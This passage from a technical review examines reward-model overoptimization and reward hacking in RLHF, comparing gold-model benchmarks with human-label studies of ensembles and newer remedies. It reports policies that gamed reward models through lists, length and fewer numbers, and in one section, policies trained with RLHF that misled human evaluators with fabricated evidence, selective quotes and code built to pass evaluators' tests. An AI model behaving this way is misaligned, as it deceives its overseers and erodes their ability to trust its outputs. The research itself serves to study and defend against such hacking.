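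Among these nine, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the final ratings. That doesn't mean a high RewardBench score is harmful, because the team picked the reward models partly for their high scores. Within such a narrow range, small differences in score can easily rank models in the wrong order, as they did for the nine matched reward models in the PPO runs.

Using DPO also made the experiment a less demanding test of the reward models than reinforcement learning would have been. All the training responses came from the original model, so no reward model had to score the output of an optimized policy.

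### Accurate judges that train worse policies

Raychev and colleagues did expose their reward models to optimized output. Their reward models are judges, which are language models that read two short stories and write down which is better. They trained answer-only judges, which give the verdict immediately, to imitate the gold model's verdicts. They trained reasoning judges, which write out their reasoning first, by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. Both kinds trained on about 21,800 pairs of human-written stories. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model on held-out pairs more often than the answer-only judges did at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

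The team then used the judges to train policies with online DPO. At each step, the current policy wrote two stories for every prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and the policy trained on the verdicts that favored one story. The gold model compared snapshots of the policies, and the team converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. The table gives the difference between the highest ratings reached with an answer-only judge and a reasoning judge of the same size.

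| Policy size | Judge size | Lead of the answer-only judge | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The less accurate kind of judge trained the better policy in seven of the eight settings, and in five of those the interval excludes zero. The intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of comparisons. There was one training run per judge in each setting, so the intervals don't show how much the results would vary between runs.

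Higher accuracy also did not always produce a better policy among versions of the same judge. During training, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge's agreement with the gold model rose from 59.7% to 82.3%, but a version saved at 79.2% trained a better policy than the final version did.

One run with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge is a clear example of overoptimization. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from that judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from the gold model fell from 803 to 501. The two scales are separate, so only the directions can be compared. Policies trained with reasoning judges lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for those trained with answer-only judges.

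The mathematics of DPO explains how a more accurate judge can do more damage. Let Δ be the log-probability lead of the better story over the worse one, relative to the initial policy. Labeling the pair the wrong way round changes the gradient of the loss by

β∇Δ

so each mistake pushes the policy in a direction that depends on the pair. As with errors in human labels, random mistakes mostly weaken the correct signal, while consistent ones add up. A judge that errs on 10% of pairs, always in favor of the more ornate story, can therefore do more damage than one that errs on 20% at random. Raychev and colleagues offer the formula as a possible explanation. They did not measure which way their judges' mistakes pointed.

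The team cautions that the answer-only judges may have done well partly because they resemble the 32-billion-parameter gold model. Like them, it learned by imitation and answers without reasoning, and it belongs to the Qwen3 family, as do all the judges. As a check, the team had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy. It preferred the answer-only side in 42 pairs, or 52.5% (interval 42% to 63%), with 17 of 40 for the 4-billion-parameter judges and 25 of 40 for the 14-billion-parameter ones. The check is inconclusive, and the second model is also a Qwen3 model that answers without reasoning.

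A high gold rating didn't guarantee varied writing either. When the policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only snapshot opened with the same line. The experiment is good evidence that accuracy on fixed pairs can mislead, but much weaker evidence that answer-only judges are better for human readers. The judges also differed in how they were trained, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

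### When a test score is informative

A fixed test set is most useful for screening out weak reward models. In the PPO runs with matched reward models, one that scored 42.0 on RewardBench 2 produced a policy that scored 56.4, visibly worse than the policy from any reward model that scored about 50 or more. The two reward models with even lower scores produced even worse policies. Above about 50, a lead of a few points is a poor reason to choose one reward model over another. Malik and colleagues advise developers to use a high-scoring reward model's training recipe on a base model from the policy's own lineage, instead of downloading the reward model itself.

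The test pairs should also resemble the choices that arise during optimization. Wen and colleagues sorted responses by gold reward and found that pairs of a middling and a poor response were most predictive of best-of-n results. Pairs of a very good and a middling response worked better for PPO, which moves the policy further. A test set of old, mediocre responses contains few such pairs. Which model wrote the responses mattered less, since using only the policy's own did not consistently improve the prediction.

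In the same study, increasing the number of responses per prompt from two to five raised the rank correlation with PPO results slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67. With a fixed annotation budget, adding responses had no clear advantage over adding prompts for predicting PPO results.

How a developer combines the scores also matters. In the Chatbot Arena experiment, a reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the final ratings better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80 compared with 0.77. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain, however good the reward model is elsewhere. With only nine reward models, the difference in correlation is weak evidence, but the reasoning applies to any policy that trains on mixed prompts.

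A small best-of-n trial is a natural next step after the test set, and it is probably enough for a developer who plans to use best-of-n. It would not have revealed the mismatch in the PPO runs, where the reward model with the best result at best-of-16 barely changed the policy's performance. For reinforcement learning, it is safer to choose a reward model by doing a short training run and evaluating the resulting policy with something other than that reward model.

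## Do gains on synthetic benchmarks hold on human preference data?

Some gains hold on human preference data. Human ratings rise and then fall under optimization, as a gold model's scores do, and one project found that simulated and human feedback ranked the main training methods in nearly the same order. Claims that a remedy eliminates hacking have held up less well. In the closest comparison, ensembles of reward models eliminated overoptimization in some gold-model experiments but only reduced hacking on human-labeled data.

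### Ensembles judged by a gold model

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested ensembles with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and proxies of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same data, differing only in random seed. The seed set the initial weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the training pairs. The paper reports experiments with clean labels and with 25% of the labels flipped.

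If the k members give a response the scores r₁ to r_k, with average r̄, the three ways of combining them are:

mean: r̄ = (1/k) Σ rᵢ

worst case: the lowest of the rᵢ

variance-penalized: r̄ − λ × (1/k) Σ (rᵢ − r̄)²

The constant λ sets how heavily disagreement counts against a response. Take three made-up responses, where A has a true quality of 2 and the others have a true quality of 1:

| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalized (λ = 0.5) |
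|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 8 | 2.4 | 1 | −1.5 |
| C | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3 | 3.0 |

One member scores response B so much too high that B beats A on the mean, but B loses to A under both conservative rules. Every member scores response C too high, so C beats A under all three rules.

The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 samples. With the 44-million-parameter proxies, neither conservative rule showed overoptimization, with or without flipped labels, but the mean did when labels were flipped. Ensembles ended with about 30% more gold reward than the average single proxy on clean labels and about 75% more on flipped labels. These percentages compare results at the largest n, so where a single proxy's gold reward had already peaked, a developer could have avoided part of the gap by drawing fewer samples.

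Under PPO without a KL penalty, the conservative rules only reduced overoptimization. Adding a small penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without notably lowering gold reward. With a single reward model, eliminating it required a penalty of 0.2, and the policy gained much less gold reward.

The members' disagreement helps explain these results. With noisy labels, the variance among members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy was trained on their mean, but only about 20% when it was trained with the variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean therefore drifted towards responses like B, which only some members overrated.

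### Ensembles trained on human labels

*Helping or Herding?*, by a team at Google, examined the same question with human-labeled data. It covered three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, the helpfulness half of Anthropic's HH dataset, and checking whether a summary was consistent with its source. The team pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times for each task. This produced 25 reward models per task and size. The team combined these into ensembles of five whose members differed either in pretraining seed or only in fine-tuning seed.

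The 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out pairs. At 3 billion parameters, their accuracy averaged 71.4% on summaries and 69.2% on helpfulness, with standard deviations below one point. But two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time when each picked the best of 16 responses.

Combining such models raises a problem because Bradley–Terry training fixes only the differences between scores for the same prompt. Suppose one member scores two responses 5 and 7, and another scores them 1 and 0. The worst-case rule takes the lower score for each response, which is the second member's both times, so the first member has no effect. The Google team prevented this by adding a small penalty on (r₊ + r₋)² to the loss, which keeps every member's scores centered near zero.

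Ensembles of reward models did better than single ones. With best-of-n on summaries, a larger reward model scored the selected summary higher than one from the initial policy in 85.3% of cases when a single 3-billion-parameter reward model made the selection, 87.3% for an ensemble whose members had different fine-tuning seeds, and 90% for one whose members had different pretraining seeds. In reinforcement learning, the larger model's scores sometimes fell while the training objective was still rising. This happened most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles whose members differed in pretraining.

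The team then looked for specific changes in the responses of policies trained against 770-million-parameter reward models:

- On the helpfulness task, the share of responses formatted as lists rose to about 50%, both for the ensemble and for three of its members. In the preference data it was about 8% among preferred and rejected responses alike.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and the longest sequence they shared with the original post also doubled.
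- Summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which leaves less to get wrong.

All of these resemble response C, because every ensemble member rewarded the change. According to the team, ensembles estimate uncertainty well for responses near the boundary between good and bad, but underestimate it far from the training data. A policy can move into that region, where all the members make the same mistake.

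### Why the conclusions differ

The two studies differ in much more than who supplied the labels:

| | Gold-model study | Human-label study |
|---|---|---|
| Preference labels | Gold model, with 0% or 25% flipped | People, on two of three tasks |
| Reward models | 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters | 220 million to 3 billion parameters |
| Ensemble members | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different pretraining or fine-tuning seeds |
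| Largest n in best-of-n | 12,500 (8.4 nats) | 64 (3.2 nats) |
| Reinforcement learning | Scores tracked during a run | Separate runs, trained roughly to convergence at several penalty strengths |
| Judge | The gold model that supplied the labels | A larger reward model trained on the same data, and PaLM 2 |
| Sign of hacking | Falling gold reward | Falling scores, plus changes in format, length and content |

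The two teams' findings are more similar than their conclusions. Both teams still saw some overoptimization when they trained policies against ensembles with little or no KL penalty, and the Google team saw explicit declines in reinforcement learning, not in best-of-n. The studies differ in too many ways to attribute the more pessimistic conclusion to human labels alone.

The choice of judge probably accounts for part of it. Write each member's score as

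rᵢ = quality + s + zᵢ

where s is an error that all members share and zᵢ is one that only member i makes. Averaging k members leaves s untouched and divides the variance of the individual errors by k. The conservative rules depend on disagreement, which s does not affect either. Suppose that both errors have a variance of 0.5. An ensemble of five then reduces the error variance from 1.0 to 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6, a reduction of 40%. Now suppose that s came from the gold model's own biases, which the proxies learned from its labels. The gold model counts s as quality, so it would report a fall from 0.5 to 0.1, or 80%. The same ensemble looks twice as effective.

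The Google study partly tests this idea. Its judges were a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the proxies, and PaLM 2, which was not trained on that data. PaLM 2's verdicts showed more hacking in reinforcement learning, with win rates falling as the policies moved further from their starting point. This is the clearest evidence from these two studies that a judge trained on the proxies' data can miss hacking. But PaLM 2 has its own biases, so some of the extra decline may not be real.

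Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, included a similar check in a gold-model experiment. The gold model, a reward model, supplied the labels for repeated rounds of DPO, and both it and GPT-4 judged the policies. The researchers called a policy hacked if it improved according to the gold model but got worse according to GPT-4. This check takes little extra work, but it can't detect a flaw that both judges reward.

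The gold-model study's recommendation to use the worst-case rule did not hold on human labels. With noisy synthetic labels, the worst-case rule avoided a decline that occurred with the mean. On human labels, the Google team found that the worst-case rule generally did worse, and the mean was usually the best or close to it. Rules more conservative than the mean did slightly better only for smaller reward models on summaries. The Google team stopped at 64 samples, so the worst-case rule might still have an advantage under heavier optimization.

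The same question applies to ensembles designed to use less compute. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) puts three scoring heads on one shared network and uses the lowest score. With a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, this matched an ensemble of three separate reward models while using less memory and training time. But heads that share a network probably share most of its errors, and both the proxy and the gold model belong to the OPT family, so a benchmark of this kind is poorly suited to showing what is lost by not using separate models.

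Neither the Cambridge nor the Google study relied on people to judge the optimized responses. This matters especially for the lists, because Bharadwaj and colleagues' results imply that people preferred the version with a list in roughly three quarters of their pairs. The rise from 8% to 50% shows that policies moved far from the preference data, but it doesn't measure how many of the new lists made the response worse.

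### When people judge the optimized policies

Stiennon and colleagues saw human ratings rise and then fall. This pattern can't be an artifact of a gold model, because people supplied both the preference labels and the final ratings. The experiment also optimized policies much further than ordinary training does, and the published samples include summaries from a policy with a KL divergence of 250 nats from its starting point.

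The same project measured how often automatic scores agreed with human labelers before and after optimization. ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary, agreed with labelers on about 57% of pairs written by the supervised policy. On pairs from the policy trained with human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, which is chance level. The reward models still agreed with labelers on 62% of these pairs. When the team used best-of-n to optimize each score directly, human ratings peaked sooner and at a much lower level for ROUGE than for any reward model.

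These results support two findings from gold-model benchmarks: heavy optimization against a proxy eventually makes outputs worse, and a better proxy delays the decline. They don't show whether the benchmarks' quantitative predictions, such as where quality peaks, also hold, because Stiennon and colleagues did not run a gold-model version of their experiment.

People also rated trained policies in Anthropic's HH project and in the *Preference Proxy Evaluations* experiment, but neither compared human feedback with simulated feedback using the same training methods.

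### Simulated annotators compared with real ones

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter policies with several methods, once on simulated preferences, with simulated judges, and once on crowdworkers' preferences, with crowdworkers as judges. The simulated annotators were 13 combinations of language models and prompts. To imitate people's inconsistency, the team flipped 25% of the simulated training labels but none of the final verdicts. All win rates are against text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022.

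The simulated and human rankings had a rank correlation of 0.98. This figure includes four models that the team did not train, such as GPT-4 and an untuned base model, which are easy to rank because they differ so much in quality. Without them the correlation is 0.94, based on six entries. Two of the six are policies trained only on demonstrations, for which simulated preferences played no part in training. That leaves four methods that test whether simulated feedback can replace human feedback. The table gives each one's gain in win rate over the starting policy, in percentage points:

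| Method | Simulated feedback and judges | Human feedback and judges |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | +10.1 | +10.8 |
| Best-of-1,024 | +8.3 | +6.4 |
| Expert iteration (imitating best-of-n responses) | +5.2 | +1.4 |
| Imitating the preferred responses | −0.1 | −6.4 |

The four methods rank in the same order in both columns, which would happen by chance one time in 24. PPO's gains are similar in both, but the other three methods gained more in simulation than on human data. Each gain has a standard error of roughly 2.5 points, so the human data can't confirm that expert iteration helped.

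A simulator can rank training methods well without producing good policies. PPO on simulated labels gained 10 points according to the simulated judges. When people judged the best policy from that training, it won 43% of comparisons, while the starting policy won 44%. A policy trained with PPO on human labels won 55%. Researchers can therefore use this simulator to choose a training method, but a particular policy's gain in simulation may not appear in human judgments.

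**Disagreement among annotators.** Dubois and colleagues also tested which features of human feedback a simulation needs in order to reproduce overoptimization. With human labels, win rates rose and then fell as the proxy reward increased, and the 13 noisy simulated annotators produced the same pattern. With a single GPT-4 prompt, win rates kept rising, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO, the reverse of the human result.

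The single GPT-4 prompt agreed with people's choices about as often as another person did, roughly two thirds of the time, but its annotations varied less. The rate at which an annotation differed from the majority of three others was 0.35 for people, 0.43 for the noisy simulated annotators and 0.1 for the GPT-4 prompt. Overoptimization was strongest with both label noise and 13 annotators, but it also seemed to appear with label noise alone.

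This is evidence from human data in support of flipping labels in gold-model benchmarks. Gao and colleagues observed overoptimization even with perfectly consistent labels, so disagreement is not its only cause. Disagreement may cause the decline to start earlier by making the proxy less accurate, in which case a simulation with consistent labels would show the same fall under stronger optimization.

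The policy trained on the GPT-4 prompt's consistent labels won 50% of human comparisons, 7 points more than the one trained on the noisy simulated labels. The noisier simulation produced worse policies even though it predicted how methods would behave with human feedback.

The comparison covered only policies that started from one 7-billion-parameter model and answered fairly simple, single-turn instructions. It also tested annotators built from prompted language models, while later gold-model experiments, including the Cambridge one, mostly use a reward model from the same framework. The correlation of 0.98 therefore doesn't measure how well that reward model stands in for people.

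The crowdworkers and the simulation were both biased toward longer responses, and policies trained on either kind of feedback gave longer answers. The crowdworkers even preferred the 7-billion-parameter PPO policy to ChatGPT, which the researchers attribute partly to having asked ChatGPT for short answers. A benchmark that matches human preferences therefore may not always measure quality.

### When optimization misleads the human judges

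Features other than length can also mislead human judges. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) trained policies on two tasks with known answers and asked people to judge whether the responses were correct. This design separates training reward, human approval and actual correctness, which other experiments often merge.

In one task, the policy answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs for difficult coding problems. Thirty-five experienced readers evaluated the answers and had three minutes per question. Ten students with programming experience evaluated the programs; they had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The evaluators did not know whether a response came from the policy before or after RLHF.

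| Task | Training reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong responses approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions | Reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

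Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, so almost none of the extra approval came from more correct answers. In the second row, evaluators did worse than chance after RLHF. That row's reward model was trained on labels from people who had no time limit, so more careful labeling did not prevent the problem.

Wen and colleagues read the responses to find out how this happened. The trained policies fabricated more convincing evidence, quoted passages selectively and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their wrong programs became harder to read and often passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. In one example, the trained policy's program passed 26.8% of the full test suite, compared with 58.3% for the initial policy's program, but only the trained policy's program passed every test the evaluator tried.

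Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds compared with 540), so less effort doesn't explain the results. Reinforcement learning itself isn't the cause either, because policies trained directly on correctness became more accurate and misled people far less often.

The programming reward is the most artificial part of the experiment. The researchers had no large set of human judgments of programs, so they designed a reward to imitate what evaluators did in a pilot study. Its correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between two evaluators' verdicts (0.63) and higher than that between correctness and human verdicts (0.49). Both policies had only 7 billion parameters and the evaluators worked under time pressure, so the size of the effect may differ for stronger models or evaluators with more time.

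A gold model trained on quick human judgments would probably have scored all three cases as successes. Gao and colleagues had noted this gap between what people approve and what they want, which gold-model experiments leave out by design. A result from a gold model can hold perfectly for human approval even if the responses don't improve. For tasks with checkable answers, an answer key can show whether the responses people approve are correct.

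Wen and colleagues also found that a detector developed on synthetic misbehavior did not transfer. They adapted a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. An earlier version scored 99.3% (guessing gives 50%) at detecting flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it. The adapted probe did little better than guessing on programs from the RLHF policy. Defenses tested only on planted flaws may therefore fail on flaws that arise during ordinary training.

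### Newer remedies

Researchers often test a new remedy first with a gold model and then on human-labeled data with a language model as the judge. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, followed this plan. Their reward model compresses each response into an internal representation S before scoring it, and training maximizes

I(S; Y) − β I(X; S | Y)

where X is the prompt and response, Y is the preference label and I measures shared information. The first term rewards information that helps predict the label. The second penalizes whatever else the representation retains, with β setting the strength of the penalty.

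InfoRM's gold-model test used a 7-billion-parameter gold model, flipped 25% of the labels and trained policies with PPO. Gold reward kept rising with InfoRM's 1.4-billion-parameter proxy but fell with a standard one. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, GPT-4 favored InfoRM's policy over those trained with other reward models.

This method is especially well suited to random label flips. Nothing in a response predicts whether a researcher flipped its label, so a compressed representation loses little by ignoring the flips. But if labelers consistently favor an authoritative tone, the tone carries information about Y, and the first term rewards the model for keeping it. The synthetic test may therefore overstate how well the method handles human mistakes.

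InfoRM's representation can also help detect reward hacking. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) measures how far an optimized response lies from the initial policy's responses in that representation, adjusting for how much those responses normally vary. Hacked responses lay much further away than normal ones and formed a separate group. But the hacking labels came from GPT-4, so the result shows that the distance matches those labels, and any hacking GPT-4 missed would count as normal.

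Better accuracy on a fixed test set is another common form of evidence. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) introduced GRM, which adds a text-generation objective to reward-model training so that the model's internal representations stay useful beyond the preference data. With a 7-billion-parameter base model and 40,000 training pairs, GRM averaged 78.3% accuracy on a test set covering chat, safety and reasoning, compared with 68.2% for a standard reward model. It also outperformed ensembles on that test set. The results on transfer to training show that such a gain is weak evidence about what happens once a policy optimizes against the reward model.

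In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) tried to get the benefits of an ensemble from one model. They copied parts of the network into eight "experts", trained these on preference data and merged them back into a single network of the original size. The number of experts active during training varied between versions. Both the proxy reward models and the 13-billion-parameter "gold" reward model used to evaluate them learned from human labels, so the gold model could share biases that the proxies learned from the data.

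With a 1.1-billion-parameter base model, this judge's scores for the policy trained on a standard reward model rose early and then collapsed. UMM-RM's policies scored higher and declined less. The benefit was smaller when GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, compared the responses. It preferred those from the best UMM-RM version in 36.4% of comparisons and those from the standard reward model's policy in 21.3%, and called the rest ties. For the UMM-RM version with the fewest active experts, the result was nearly even, at 28.9% to 27.1%.

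The two judges, both models rather than people, also ranked one pair of methods differently. The version with four active experts generally earned higher gold scores than an ensemble using the mean, but the ensemble's policy won more often when GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, 17.1% to 11.8%.

UMM-RM's accuracy on human-labeled pairs improved partly because the baselines were poor. On the harmlessness half of HH, one standard reward model was right 38.6% of the time and the best UMM-RM version was right 50.8% of the time, which is about chance. On the helpfulness half, the 1.1-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 44.6% to 57.6%.

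*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes R2M, a method that feeds the policy's internal activations into the reward model and retrains the reward model's final layers at every step. The new training pairs need no human labels, because R2M treats the response the reward model scores highest for each prompt as preferred and the one it scores lowest as rejected. For an 8-billion-parameter policy, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 34.5% with R2M, compared with 28.4% with ordinary reinforcement learning.

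Huang and colleagues take R2M's better final results as evidence that it resists overoptimization, because its policies achieved them despite moving further from their starting point. But a final win rate doesn't show whether performance peaked higher or declined less afterward. Labeling pairs by the reward model's own scores could also reinforce an error it already makes, and a judge with the same mistaken preference would not detect it.

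The table shows these results alongside those for ensembles. The results in every row were scored by a model or against a fixed set of labels, so none of these gains has the kind of human confirmation that Stiennon and colleagues or Dubois and colleagues obtained for their policies.

| Remedy | Source | Setting | Result | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, conservative rules | *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* | Synthetic labels, 25% flipped | No decline under best-of-n; about 75% more final reward than a single proxy | The gold model that supplied the labels |
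| Ensemble, different pretraining seeds | *Helping or Herding?* | Human labels | 90% win rate under best-of-n, compared with 85.3% for a single reward model; some hacking remained in reinforcement learning | Larger reward model trained on the same data |
| Three heads on one network | Ahmed and colleagues | Synthetic benchmark | About the same gold reward as a full ensemble | Gold model from the same family |
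| InfoRM | Miao and colleagues | Synthetic labels, 25% flipped | Gold reward kept rising | The gold model that supplied the labels |
| InfoRM | Miao and colleagues | Human-labeled helpfulness data | Preferred to policies trained with other reward models | GPT-4 |
| GRM | *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* | Fixed test set | 78.3% accuracy, compared with 68.2% | Labels of the test set |
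| UMM-RM | Fu and Xue | Human labels | Higher scores and a smaller decline | Larger reward model trained on the same data |
| UMM-RM, best version | Fu and Xue | Human labels | 36.4% wins and 21.3% losses against a standard reward model's policy | GPT-4.1 nano |
| R2M | Huang and colleagues | AlpacaEval | 34.5% length-controlled win rate, compared with 28.4% | GPT-4 |
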